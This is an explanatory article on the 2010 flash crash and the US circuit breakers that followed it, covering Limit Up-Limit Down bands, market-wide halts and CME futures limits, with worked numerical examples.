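# Market circuit breakers after the 2010 flash crash and the case for automatic halts

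## The flash crash of 6 May 2010

A market circuit breaker is a rule that halts or limits trading when a price or an index moves by a set amount. United States exchanges adopted their first one after the crash of October 1987. Most of those in use today date from the years after the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices fell by more than 5% in a few minutes and then recovered almost as fast. A circuit breaker normally halts trading automatically under a rule written in advance, so nobody has to make a decision at the time. Supporters argue that a failure lasting seconds leaves no time to find its cause first. Some economists answer that a halt can deepen a fall. Other people would rather stop faulty orders at the firm that sends them, or leave the decision to someone who can see what is happening. The question has recently come up for AI agents, which also act faster than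 a person can follow.

Almost every argument on the subject goes back to that one afternoon, which takes a little vocabulary to follow.

### The markets and who watches them

An exchange keeps an order book for each share, a running list of unmatched orders. Orders to buy are bids and orders to sell are offers; the spread is the difference between the highest bid and the lowest offer. A trader who doesn't want to wait sends a market order, which trades at the best price in the book and, once the orders at that price run out, at the next best. Suppose the bids for a share are 300 shares at $40.00, 200 at $39.90 and 100 at $39.00. A market order to sell 600 shares uses up all three, leaving the next seller with any lower bids that remain.

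Liquidity is the volume of orders waiting near the current price. Much of it comes from market makers, firms that quote both a bid and an offer and earn the spread between them. Many investors leave stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell once the price drops to a chosen level. A stop-loss usually becomes a market order at that level, so one such sale can push the price down to the trigger of the next.

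A futures contract fixes a price today for a deal that settles on a later date. The E-mini, which trades on the CME Group's exchange in Chicago, is a futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. In May 2010 one contract represented roughly $55,000 worth of shares. A fund that owns billions of dollars of shares and fears a fall can keep them and sell E-minis, so that a profit on the futures offsets the loss on the shares. An exchange-traded fund (ETF) has shares that trade on an exchange and normally track the value of what it holds. The most important ETF here is SPY, which tracks the S&P 500. Arbitrageurs buy whichever of these products is cheaper and sell whichever is more expensive, which keeps their prices together and spreads a fall in Chicago to New York almost at once.

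Stocks and futures have separate federal regulators. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees shares, ETFs and the exchanges that trade them, while the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees futures, including the E-mini. The stock exchanges largely regulate themselves under the SEC's oversight. They write their own trading rules and submit them to the SEC for approval, as does the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates brokers.

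By 2010 computers did most of the trading. The U.S. Senate's *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge* (2010) records testimony by Gary Gensler, then chairman of the CFTC, that about 88% of futures trading took place on electronic platforms. He said an investor could pick an algorithm from a pull-down menu with a few clicks and let it feed a large order into the market piece by piece. High-frequency traders are a narrower group. Their computers buy and sell in enormous volume within fractions of a second, and the firms seldom hold large positions for long.

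Trading was also spread across many venues. According to the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), in the twenty minutes before the worst of the crash Nasdaq handled about 26% of trades in American shares, a newer exchange called BATS 17%, and NYSE Arca, an electronic sister exchange of the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), 15.5%. The NYSE itself handled less than 12%, and more than a fifth of trades took place off the exchanges. Federal rules generally require an exchange to pass an order to another exchange that shows a better price, but two of the exceptions to those rules applied that day.

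### Thirteen minutes in the futures market

Greece looked close to default that day, and by 2:30 p.m. Eastern time the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, was already down about 2.5%. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a trade-press account of the final staff report, the bids waiting in the E-mini had fallen from $6 billion in the morning to about $2.65 billion early that afternoon. Bids in SPY had fallen from about $275 million to $200 million.

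At 2:32 a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. The staff report did not name the firm, but the press widely identified it as Waddell & Reed. Only two trades in the previous twelve months had been as large, and one of them was by the same firm. The firm took over five hours to complete that earlier sale, with people handling part of it, but only about twenty minutes to complete this one.

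The algorithm aimed to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of price or time. If 50,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it would try to sell about 4,500 in the next. This rule is sensible when heavy volume means there are plenty of willing buyers. But a contract adds to volume every time it changes hands, so ten traders passing one contract around add ten to the total even if none of them wants to keep it.

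High-frequency firms, arbitrageurs and ordinary buyers bought the first contracts. The high-frequency firms built up a net holding of about 3,300 contracts, roughly as much as they ever carry, and quickly sold some 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44. In the same minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, over a third of the market's volume. The algorithm responded to the higher volume by selling faster, and the E-mini fell about 3% in those minutes. Arbitrageurs bought the futures and sold SPY or baskets of shares against them, which pushed SPY down by about as much.

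In the fifteen seconds from 2:45:13 p.m., high-frequency firms traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total, but increased their net holdings by only about 200. The staff report called this a "hot potato" effect. The price fell another 1.7% in those seconds, and buyers withdrew until the waiting bids totalled $58 million, less than 1% of that morning's level.

At 2:45:28 the CME's computers paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. A check called stop logic had found a trade that would have set off a string of stop-loss orders and carried the price outside its permitted range of six points in either direction. Lee, Cheng and Koh explain in *Would Price Limits Have Made Any Difference to the “Flash Crash”* that traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause but could not complete a trade. The same check had paused the E-mini several times during the financial crisis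 of autumn 2008. The price began to rise when trading resumed, and by 2:53 it had climbed from its low of 1,056 to 1,118. How much the pause contributed to this recovery is part of the debate over halts.

The fund's algorithm kept selling until 2:51. It had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, so it must have sold the remaining 40,000 or so, more than half the order, while the market was recovering.

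The Dow fell as low as 9,872.57, about 9% below the previous day's close and just short of the 10% fall that would have triggered the older market-wide circuit breakers. It closed down 3.2%.

### The collapse in single shares and funds

Most shares fell and recovered with the index. About 86% of the securities that trade on American exchanges never fell as much as 10% below their 2:40 p.m. price. The other 14% fell at least that far, and a couple of hundred of them lost nearly all their value for a few seconds or minutes. Much of this decline happened after the E-mini had begun to recover.

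The trouble started inside the trading firms, many of which ran software that stopped trading when prices moved too sharply. Many of these systems tripped together, and people then had to decide whether to switch them back on. Participants told the staff they had worried that the prices might be bad data, that they might breach their risk limits, and that the exchanges might cancel some of their trades but not the offsetting ones. Several feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Some firms widened their spreads, some quoted by hand for fewer shares, and some stopped trading. At the same time, dealers who usually fill small investors' orders from their own stock sent those orders to the exchanges, where the order books were emptying.

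Only stub quotes remained at the bottom of many order books. Exchange rules obliged market makers to post both a bid and an offer, and a firm that did not want to trade could technically comply with a bid of one cent or an offer of nearly $100,000. Nobody expected these quotes to trade, but a market order takes the best price available, and once the real bids had gone, that price was a cent. The CFTC and SEC counted 7,416 trades at five cents or less among those the exchanges later cancelled.

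Their second-by-second figures for individual securities show how uneven the damage was:

| Security | Price at 2:00 p.m. | Most extreme price | Time of extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | $127.00 | $116.00 | 2:46:32 |
| 3M | $85.64 | $67.98 | 2:46:06 |
| Procter & Gamble | $62.52 | $39.37 | 2:47:15 |
| Accenture | $41.78 | $0.01 | 2:47:54 |
| Vanguard Total Stock Market ETF | $56.88 | $0.15 | 2:55:32 |
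| Sotheby's | $32.15 | $99,999.9999 | 2:57:08 |

Bids for Accenture, a large consulting company, fell from about $30 to a cent in seven seconds. Within a single second, some people sold shares for a penny while others paid more than $30. The same problem affected buyers of shares in Sotheby's, the auction house, whose orders reached a placeholder offer near the highest price in the order book.

Short sellers, who sell borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price, made about 70% of the sales against stub quotes between 2:45 and 2:50, and about 90% in the next five minutes. Selling short at one cent a share makes little sense, because the price can barely fall any further. Lee and colleagues infer that computers placed at least some of these orders, since no experienced trader would have.

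ETFs were hit hardest, making up about a tenth of all securities but 227 of the 326 in which the exchanges cancelled trades. The staff offered several possible reasons but did not settle on one. Market makers in an ETF protect themselves by trading the shares it holds, so they have good reason to stop quoting when they cannot trust or access those shares' prices. Institutions also use ETFs to get out of the market quickly, and small investors had left many stop-loss orders on them. The Vanguard fund, which holds a slice of practically every listed American company, traded at 15 cents ten minutes after the broad market had begun to recover, so a change in the value of those companies cannot explain the price.

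An exception to the order-routing rules may also have contributed. Exchanges may declare "self-help" and stop sending orders to another exchange that repeatedly fails to respond within one second. Nasdaq did this to NYSE Arca at 2:37, and a smaller exchange with the same owner as Nasdaq followed a minute later. Nearly all ETFs have their main listing on NYSE Arca, so this could have cut sellers off from the exchange with the most bids. But brokers could still reach Arca directly, and the staff did not conclude that self-help had done much harm.

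The NYSE's slow-down mechanism was the other exception. The exchange set a liquidity replenishment point for each share, a price move large enough to switch that share temporarily from automatic trading to a manual auction. The pause was meant to give buyers time to turn up. The NYSE still displayed a quote during the pause, but nobody could trade against it immediately, and other venues were free to ignore it and went on trading the share. About 1,000 securities hit such a point between 2:30 and 3:00 that afternoon, compared with a little over 200 in the half hour before.

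It is hard to tell from the record whether the slow-downs helped or hurt. Critics argue that they took the NYSE's bids out of reach and sent sellers to thinner order books elsewhere. The times Lee and colleagues give for two shares fit this argument. The NYSE slowed Procter & Gamble at 2:45:52, and the price reached its low 83 seconds later. It slowed Accenture at 2:46:10, and the penny trades came 104 seconds after that. But the slow-down they list for 3M came at 2:50:36, several minutes after that share's low.

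There are also reasons not to blame the mechanism for too much. Nearly 83% of the securities with cancelled trades did not trade on the NYSE, so its slow-downs cannot have affected them directly. The exchange had no trades to cancel, while Nasdaq had 12,306. The mechanism's defenders believe that the pauses drew in extra buyers. The mechanism does seem to have protected the NYSE's own customers, but the staff did not establish whether it did so at the expense of customers elsewhere.

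### The dispute over causes

Procter & Gamble shares began to fall only at 2:44 p.m., about four minutes after the indexes had started to plunge, so an early rumour that a mistyped order for the stock had caused the crash was wrong. Staff at the SEC and the CFTC found no evidence of a typing error, hacking or terrorism, and the CFTC staff found no serious malfunction either. At the Senate hearing, Jim Bunning, a Republican senator from Kentucky, concluded that the markets had apparently worked as they were supposed to under the rules of the time.

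The final staff report put most weight on the 75,000-contract sale. The timing supports this, since the sale began at 2:32 and the heavy selling came soon after. The rule about volume also explains why the pressure grew as the market weakened. In *Crash Cart*, a CFTC commissioner's statement, Chilton (2010) accepts that the sale sent the markets into shock but says "there was no one culprit", pointing to the news from Europe and to liquidity that was already drying up.

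The E-mini trading figures support his account. Between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., traders who were leaving the market, rather than passing contracts along, sold about 80,000 contracts net. The fund sold about 35,000 of these, a large amount for one seller but less than half the total. Buyers who meant to hold their contracts took only about 50,000. Intermediaries and arbitrageurs had to absorb the remaining 30,000, and high-frequency firms could take on a little over 3,000.

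Over the next 23 minutes, committed sellers sold more than 110,000 further contracts, but the price rose because committed buyers bought just as many. The fund was selling in both periods, but more people were ready to buy in the second. The price mattered so much because, by 2:45, shares had become cheap enough to attract buyers, some of whom needed a few minutes to act.

High-frequency traders, whom the public most often blames for the crash, cannot have supplied the net selling, because their combined holdings kept returning to around zero. Sixteen such accounts traded over 1,455,000 E-mini contracts that day, almost a third of the total. They may still have made the crash worse. They sold as prices fell between 2:41 and 2:44, competing with the fund for scarce bids, and their trading with each other raised the volume figure that set the fund's pace.

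The evidence from the share market is more mixed. Exchange data on the ten largest suppliers of liquidity at each venue suggest that, as a group, they continued to supply more than they took. But the data cover share counts, not prices, so they would include a bid for a thousand shares at half the usual price, which would help a seller little. Market participants also told the staff that at least some of the large electronic firms had withdrawn.

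Lee and colleagues simulated a market of computer traders, including trend-followers, a market maker and imitation small investors, and ran nine versions of it. They found no direct link between the crash and high-frequency trading as such. They blame the number of strategies reacting to the same signals in the same way, together with safety mechanisms that switched on at different times in shares, futures and ETFs. A simulation like this can show that such a combination is enough to produce a crash, but not that it produced this one. The uneven slow-downs in New York remain the explanation with the best independent support.

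American authorities named another suspect in April 2015, when they charged Navinder Sarao, a British trader who worked from his parents' house in west London, with spoofing the E-mini. Spoofing means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them, to mislead other traders about supply or demand. Sarao's program kept large sell orders a little above the market price and moved them whenever the price moved. According to the CFTC, these made up at least a fifth of all E-mini sell orders in the order book on 6 May. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to wire fraud and spoofing, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home confinement.

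His guilt does not settle what caused the crash. The 2010 preliminary report noted many more sell orders than buy orders in the E-mini between 2:30 and 2:45, but a count of waiting orders cannot separate real ones from fake ones. His orders may well have helped to drive buyers away. But by the government's account, he switched the program off at about 2:40, before the steepest part of the fall, and he had used the same method on many other days without a crash. The fund had also made a sale of this size before without a crash. Both he and the fund seem more likely to have contributed to the crash, on an afternoon when the order book was already thin, than to have been its sole cause.

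### How long the explanation took

The CFTC and SEC had to reconstruct a day on which more than 19 billion shares traded, with quotes for over 7,800 securities at every exchange for every millisecond. Each exchange kept its records in its own format, and the same trader could appear under different names at different brokers. By the time of the preliminary report, the CFTC's staff had received over 307,000 files. The agencies remarked that although trading now happened in microseconds, the collection of data about it was "neither standardized nor fully automated".

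The CFTC's page of official documents, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, dates the preliminary report to 18 May. That report described a seller who traded from about 2:32 to 2:51, accounted for an average of 9% of volume and kept selling as the price recovered. It listed hypotheses that further analysis might overturn, but identified no main cause. The final report followed on 30 September, 147 days after the crash, which had lasted about twenty minutes. A joint advisory committee published its recommendations on 18 February 2011.

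Schapiro and Gensler (2010) presented the final report to the public on 1 October in *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler*. According to FOW, they said the report reaffirmed the importance of several steps their agencies had already taken. One was a new circuit breaker for individual shares, which had been running since 10 June.

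## The rules adopted after the crash and how they work

The United States introduced a circuit breaker for single shares in June 2010. It already had one for the whole market, adopted in 1988, but that breaker did not halt trading on 6 May, for reasons that go back to the 1987 crash that led to its adoption.

### The breakers of 1988

On Monday 19 October 1987 the Dow fell 508 points, or 22.6%, its largest one-day percentage fall on record. The volume of orders overwhelmed the markets' systems and trades were reported late, according to a 1998 staff report by the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, which is made up of the heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the CFTC. By midday on Tuesday, heavy selling had stopped trading in many individual shares, and several options and futures exchanges suspended trading without coordinating with one another. There were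 rumours that some clearing houses, which guarantee that trades settle, were in financial trouble. Prices recovered that afternoon, and the Dow closed up 6%.

A presidential task force under Nicholas Brady, then chairman of the investment bank Dillon Read, reported in January 1988 that breakdowns during the crash had in effect acted as circuit breakers by stopping trading. It recommended replacing "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure" with planned halts coordinated across shares, options and futures.

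The exchanges adopted such halts that October. Trading stopped for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points from its previous close, and for two hours if it fell 400 points. When the SEC approved the rules, it said they were not an attempt to keep prices from reaching new levels.

At the time, 250 and 400 points were about 12% and 20% of the Dow. The Working Group had expected to review them every quarter, but the exchanges left them alone for eight years while share prices rose. By July 1996 a fall of 250 points was only 4.5%, a bad day but hardly a crash. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing of Amendment* (2022), a later order on the same rules, traces the changes:

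| Approved | First trigger | Halt | Second trigger | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1988 | 250 points | 1 hour | 400 points | 2 hours |
| July 1996 | 250 points | 30 minutes | 400 points | 1 hour |
| January 1997 | 350 points | 30 minutes | 550 points | 1 hour |
| April 1998 | 10% | Up to 1 hour | 20% | 1 or 2 hours, or the rest of the day |

The rules of January 1997 halted the market on only one day. On 27 October 1997 the Dow reached the 350-point trigger at 2:36 p.m., down about 4.5%. Trading resumed at 3:06, prices dropped quickly, and at 3:30 the index reached the 550-point trigger. The rules then required a one-hour halt, but only half an hour of trading remained, so the market closed early. The next day the Dow gained 4.7%.

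The President's Working Group on Financial Markets concluded that the market had not needed either halt. The Dow had fallen as far as the first trigger on 11 other days since 1945. Brokers had no serious trouble with cash or computer systems, and most traders simply waited for the first halt to end. Half of the S&P 500 shares on the NYSE reopened within two minutes, compared with six minutes at the morning opening on a comparable day the week before. The staff were more concerned about the early close, because firms that hold options and futures need to adjust their positions before the contracts expire. If 27 October had been an expiry day, some firms could have lost heavily because the market was closed.

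The NYSE had another device with an outdated trigger. When S&P 500 futures fell 12 points, a procedure called the sidecar diverted computerised orders for whole baskets of shares into a separate file for five minutes, so the exchange could see whether sellers far outnumbered buyers. The Chicago exchange raised the matching limit on its futures to 15 points and later to 25, but the NYSE kept its trigger at 12. The sidecar took effect 37 times in 1997 alone. The file never held an imbalance large enough to justify a halt in any share.

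In April 1998 the exchanges replaced the point triggers with falls of 10%, 20% and 30%, and began to recalculate the equivalent number of points every quarter. They also tried to prevent another early close except in a disaster. A 10% fall halted trading for an hour if it came before 2:00 p.m. and for half an hour if it came between 2:00 and 2:30. From 2:30 onwards, a 10% fall did not trigger a halt.

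That last provision mattered on 6 May 2010. The Dow was down only about 2.5% at 2:30 that afternoon, and by the time its loss neared 10%, the 10% trigger had lapsed for the day. The lowest trigger still in force was 20%, which would have closed the market until the next morning. The usual explanation for why the breakers didn't halt trading, that the Dow fell about 9% and the trigger was 10%, leaves this out. Connault (2020), writing for the stock exchange IEX, reports a consensus afterwards that a halt would have been better.

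### The first changes in 2010

The market-wide breakers' second weakness was that they tracked only an index, while the worst prices on 6 May were in individual shares and ETFs.

On 10 June, five weeks after the crash, the SEC (2010) approved a pause for single shares. If the price of a covered share moved 10% in five minutes, up or down, every exchange and every dealer trading it elsewhere had to stop trading it for five minutes. The uniform rule answered one complaint about the NYSE's slow-downs, that other venues had been free to ignore them. Exchanges had still been acting separately after the crash. Barr (2010), in *SEC administers a flash crash antidote*, reports that Nasdaq had announced its own protection the week before, and quotes Joe Saluzzi of the brokerage Themis Trading complaining that the exchanges "can't play in the same sandbox".

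The pause began as a pilot covering the S&P 500. In September the SEC (2010) extended it to the Russell 1000, an index of large American companies, and to certain ETFs. It did not apply before 9:45 a.m. or after 3:35 p.m., when prices usually move most.

The exchanges also dealt with stub quotes, through rules that the SEC (2010) approved on 8 November and that took effect on 6 December. The rules made market makers keep their quotes within a set distance of the best prices in the market. The distance was 8% for shares under the new pause rule, or 20% near the open and the close, when the pause did not apply, and 30% for other shares. A quote could drift a further 1.5 percentage points away before the firm had to replace it. If the best bid for a share under the pause rule was $40.00, a market maker had to bid at least $36.80, and could leave that bid in place until it was 9.5% from the best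 bid.

The limit on how far below the best bid market makers may quote would have prevented many of the one-cent trades of 6 May, because a market order that used up the real bids would have met another bid a few dollars lower. But the limit is set relative to the current best bid, so the floor moves down with the market and can slow a collapse without stopping it.

The single-share pause also had a flaw. It was triggered by a change in the trade price, so at least one trade at a bad price had to take place before it could start. A market order could still run down an empty order book and sell at prices far below the 10% mark before the pause began. By November the SEC's staff were considering a mechanism to prevent such trades.

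### How the price bands work

The exchanges and FINRA filed the Limit Up-Limit Down plan, or LULD, with the SEC on 5 April 2011. The SEC approved it as a pilot on 31 May 2012, it began operating on 8 April 2013, and the SEC made it permanent on 11 April 2019. The plan covers nearly every share and ETF that trades on a United States exchange, between 9:30 a.m. and 4:00 p.m., but not options, rights or warrants. The exchanges have proposed simpler, fixed bands for the overnight trading due to start on 6 December 2026.

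The current text, which appears in the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), starts from a reference price for each stock, the arithmetic mean of the prices of eligible trades over the previous five minutes. Each trade counts equally, whether it is for 100 shares or 10,000. Two data processors calculate the reference price, one run by the Securities Industry Automation Corporation and the other by Nasdaq. They also combine quotes and trades from all the exchanges into a single public feed.

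The processors update the average continuously, but they change the reference price only when the average has moved at least 1% away from it. Each new reference price then stays in force for at least 30 seconds. If the reference price is $25.00, it stays there when the average falls to $24.80 but changes to $24.75 when the average reaches that level. If nobody trades the share for five minutes, the old reference price stays in place.

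The day's first reference price is normally the opening price on the exchange where the company has its main listing. For the next five minutes, the average includes only trades since the opening. If the share has not opened by 9:35, the processors base the first reference price on trades elsewhere in the market.

The price bands lie a fixed percentage on either side of the reference price:

Price band = reference price ± (reference price × percentage)

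The percentage depends on the share's tier and its closing price the day before. Tier 1 consists of the S&P 500, the Russell 1000 and the more heavily traded ETFs. Tier 2 covers all other securities in the plan.

| Previous close | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Above $3.00 | 5% | 10% |
| $0.75 to $3.00 | 20% | 20% |
| Below $0.75 | 75% or 15 cents, whichever is less | 75% or 15 cents, whichever is less |

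For the cheapest shares, the band is 15 cents each way when the reference price is above 20 cents, and 75% of the reference price when it is lower. A share at 60 cents can therefore trade between 45 and 75 cents, while one at 16 cents has a band of 12 cents each way. For ETFs that aim to multiply an index's daily return, the plan multiplies the percentage by the same number. A fund that aims for three times the index's return has a band of 30% if it closed above $3.00.

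In the last 25 minutes of trading, from 3:35 p.m., the percentages double for all Tier 1 shares and for Tier 2 shares at or below $3.00. They stay the same for Tier 2 shares above $3.00, so during this period shares above that price have a 10% band in both tiers. The doubling once covered more shares at the open and the close. The amendment that made the plan permanent removed some of it, effective 24 February 2020.

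Every trading venue must have procedures to prevent trades below the lower band or above the upper one. Venues must also not display offers below the lower band or bids above the upper band. Bids below the lower band may stay visible, but the processors mark them as unavailable for trading. Exchanges differ in how they handle an order that reaches the band, and the LULD Plan's website refers traders to each market's rules. The bands do not apply to the opening, reopening and closing auctions on the listing exchange.

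The plan also includes a pause, because the bands alone could hold a share at the wrong price. If a company announces that its main product has failed, its shares may be worth 30% less, and a rigid band would keep sellers from finding buyers at the lower price. A share enters a limit state when the best offer equals the lower band and no bid is high enough to meet it, or when the best bid equals the upper band and no offer is low enough to meet it. The processors then flag the quote and stop updating the reference price and the bands.

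The limit state lasts up to 15 seconds. Trading continues, but only at prices inside or on the bands. The limit state ends if traders fill or cancel every order in the quotes that caused it, and the processors then calculate new bands from the latest five-minute average. Otherwise the listing exchange declares a trading pause. According to the LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), about one in nine limit states ended in a pause in 2025.

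During the pause, nobody can trade the share on any venue, but traders can still enter and display bids and offers. After five minutes, the listing exchange tries to reopen it with an auction, which collects the waiting orders and looks for a single price at which they can trade. Meanwhile, the processors publish the auction's reference price, the limits on its final price, and the number of times the exchange has extended it. The pause can last longer than five minutes because it ends when the listing exchange reports a reopening price. Other venues must wait until the processors have published new bands around that price before trading again.

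The plan also lets other venues resume trading a share if a technical fault prevents the listing exchange from reopening it by auction, but no earlier than ten minutes after the pause began. The reference price is then the band at which the share was stuck before the pause, and the bands are three times their normal width for the first 30 seconds. If a pause is still running in the last ten minutes of the day, the exchange skips the reopening and goes straight to its closing auction.

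The listing exchange must use its judgement in one situation, the straddle state, in which the best bid lies below the lower band while the best offer is well inside it. Nobody can sell to that bid, but the share has not entered a limit state because no offer is at the band. A straddle state can last a long time in a thinly traded share without doing any harm. The exchange may, but need not, declare a pause if trading looks abnormal.

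| Step | Who carries it out | Room for judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate the reference price and bands | Data processors | None |
| Block trades outside the bands | Each trading venue | None |
| Flag a limit state and freeze the bands | Data processors | None |
| Declare a pause after 15 seconds | Listing exchange | None |
| Declare a pause in a straddle state | Listing exchange | Yes, under its own written policies |
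| Reopen the share | Listing exchange | Little; it follows set auction procedures |
| Declare a regulatory halt | Listing exchange | Yes, under its own rules |

### A burst of selling in a $25 share

Take a Tier 1 share with a reference price of $25.00. The bands are 5% away on each side, at $23.75 and $26.25. For the past five minutes the share has traded about twice a second, always at $25.00. At 11:00 a.m. a faulty program at one trading firm starts to sell, taking whatever bids it can find. There are ten trades in each second of the fall:

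| Time | Trade price | Five-minute average |
|---|---|---|
| 11:00:01 | $24.90 | $25.00 |
| 11:00:02 | $24.75 | $24.99 |
| 11:00:03 | $24.55 | $24.99 |
| 11:00:04 | $24.30 | $24.98 |
| 11:00:05 | $24.05 | $24.96 |
| 11:00:06 | $23.85 | $24.94 |
| 11:00:07 | $23.75 | $24.93 |

In seven seconds the price has fallen 5%, but the average has fallen only 0.3%, because almost all the trades it includes took place before the burst. The average would have to fall to $24.75 to change the reference price, so the bands stay at $23.75 and $26.25 while the share price falls towards the lower one.

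At 11:00:08 the program has used up every bid at or above $23.75, and the best remaining bid is $23.50. The program still has 20,000 shares to sell. The exchange cannot sell them at $23.50, so it offers them at $23.75. The best offer now equals the lower band, and the limit state begins.

Over the next few seconds, other traders buy 12,000 of the shares at $23.75. Then they stop, perhaps because they suspect bad news. At 11:00:23 the 15 seconds are up and 8,000 shares are still on offer, so the listing exchange declares a pause. The firm now has at least five minutes to find the fault and cancel the rest of its order, while other traders check for news and place bids. If the auction at 11:05:23 produces a price of $24.40, that becomes the new reference price, and trading resumes with bands of $23.18 and $25.62.

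If buyers had taken all 20,000 shares by 11:00:18, say in 40 separate trades, the limit state would have ended with no pause. The new average, including those trades, would be about $24.85, and the lower band would move down to $23.61. If the program had more to sell, it could push the price down another 14 cents before the next limit state.

Under the pause rule of June 2010, the same program would have kept selling, at $23.50 and below, until the share had fallen 10% to $22.50. If the bids between $23.50 and some absurdly low price had disappeared, the trade that triggered the pause could itself have been at that low price.

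Because the reference price is an average, LULD responds mainly to the speed of a fall. Suppose a share drops steadily by 1% a minute, with trades arriving evenly. The five-minute average is roughly the price two and a half minutes earlier, or about 2.5% above the current price. The reference price can lag that average by up to 1% more, so it is at most about 3.5% above the current price. The share can therefore lose 18% in twenty minutes without touching a 5% band.

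### The market-wide breaker

A separate rule deals with long falls, provided that they affect the whole market. On 31 May 2012, the day it approved the LULD pilot, the SEC also approved new market-wide breakers. The triggers are now falls of 7%, 13% and 20% from the previous day's close. The S&P 500 has replaced the Dow as the index that counts, and the exchanges recalculate the trigger points every day instead of every quarter. If the S&P 500 closed at 7,000 the day before, the levels would be:

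| Level | Fall from the close | Index level | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% (490 points) | 6,510 | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 2 | 13% (910 points) | 6,090 | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 3 | 20% (1,400 points) | 5,600 | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

Levels 1 and 2 can each halt trading only once a day. If the index falls to 6,510 at 10:00 a.m., trading stops until 10:15. If prices then recover to 6,700 and fall back through 6,510, trading continues, and the next halt comes only at 6,090. If the index reaches 6,090 at 3:20 p.m., the market stops for 15 minutes and can still reopen before the close. If it reaches 6,090 at 3:30, trading continues, and only a fall to 5,600 would stop it.

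The triggers respond only to falls, whereas the LULD bands also stop sudden rises. The trigger levels are fixed for the day, so a fall to 6,510 counts the same whether it takes ten minutes or five hours.

A 7% trigger would very probably have halted trading on 6 May 2010, since the cut-off for such halts would still have been more than half an hour away. The halt might not have helped every share, because a market-wide rule cannot stop a single ETF, such as Vanguard's, from continuing to fall after the index has turned. LULD covers such cases.

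The way the index is calculated can delay a halt. S&P Dow Jones Indices publishes an official value every second, using each share's latest eligible trade, or its previous close if it has not yet traded that day. Connault showed that this mattered a great deal in the first few minutes of trading on 9 March 2020, the first of four days that month with a Level 1 halt. SPY had already fallen 7% before the market opened at 9:30. Many NYSE shares had not opened by then because the exchange's opening auction is partly manual, and the index did not reach the trigger until 9:34:13.

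When the S&P 500 falls far enough to trigger a market-wide halt, the data processors send a breach message to the exchanges. Each exchange stops trading the stocks it lists and sends back one halt message per stock, which the processors pass on to everyone else. A few trades can still go through in the meantime. On 9 March 2020, NYSE Arca completed a trade of 100 eBay shares more than 60 milliseconds after Nasdaq, which lists the stock, had stopped trading it.

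During the halt, the listing exchange accepts new orders and cancellations but doesn't match orders. Its order book can therefore show bids above asking prices, which in normal trading would produce a sale at once. When the 15 minutes end, the exchange combines these orders in a reopening auction. Computers don't need 15 minutes to do this, but as Connault notes, the halt is that long for people's benefit, and regulators have cut it from an hour in 1988 to 30 minutes in 1996 and then to 15.

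The market-wide rules remained a pilot for longer than LULD. They were initially set to run as long as the LULD pilot, but when LULD became permanent in 2019, the exchanges separated the two and extended the market-wide pilot year by year. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2021) records the NYSE's July 2021 proposal to make the pilot permanent with the same triggers and halt lengths. The SEC did not approve it straight away because it wanted to know why the NYSE would not have to take part in its own tests of the system or keep assessing whether the design still suited the market.

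The NYSE amended the proposal in February 2022, and the SEC made the rules permanent on 16 March 2022, two days before the pilot would have expired. Under the final version, the NYSE must take part in every industry-wide test. The exchanges and FINRA must send the SEC an analysis within six months of any halt, and must also review the rules when the market falls 5%. The duty to review matters because the old point triggers had gone eight years without a change.

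### Limits on futures

If only share trading stopped, people could still sell E-minis, and everyone could see from the futures price where shares were heading when they reopened. The CME therefore has corresponding rules, though they work differently.

According to CME Group's *Frequently Asked Questions*, S&P 500 futures have price limits 7%, 13% and 20% below a reference price. The reference price is the volume-weighted average price of the main E-mini contract in the last 30 seconds of the previous day's share trading. When the price reaches a limit, trading can continue at or above it, but the exchange rejects any offer below it. For example, if the reference price is 7,000 and the E-mini falls to the 7% limit of 6,510, people can still trade at 6,510 or higher.

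Futures trading halts only if the S&P 500 index triggers the market-wide breaker. The E-mini can therefore stay at its limit while shares keep trading, for example if the index is down 6.5%. Traders who want to sell futures below the 6,510 limit must wait, or sell SPY or the underlying shares instead. That could shift selling pressure to New York, much as arbitrage did in 2010.

When the breaker trips, futures resume ten minutes after the halt began, five minutes before shares are due to start reopening. The futures limit widens to 13% after a Level 1 halt and to 20% after a Level 2 halt, so the E-mini can give a first indication of where the market is heading. Only the 20% limit applies from 3:25 p.m. Eastern time, the same cut-off time as for shares.

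Coordination between the stock and futures markets has depended partly on people. According to the NYSE's account of the March 2020 halts, which the SEC published in a 2021 notice, the NYSE opened a conference call with the other exchanges, the regulators and the clearing houses when a halt looked likely. The CME did not subscribe to the data feeds that carry the automatic messages for shares, so its staff waited to hear of the breach on the call and then stopped trading by hand, which took about a minute each time. During these delays, traders bought and sold a total of about 4,400 futures and options contracts over the four halts, and the CME let all of those trades stand.

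From 6:00 p.m. to 9:30 a.m. Eastern time, S&P 500 futures cannot trade more than 7% above or below the afternoon's closing level. This overnight limit was 5% until October 2020, when the CME raised it to match the first trigger for shares. A second rule pauses the contract for two minutes if it moves more than 3.5% within an hour.

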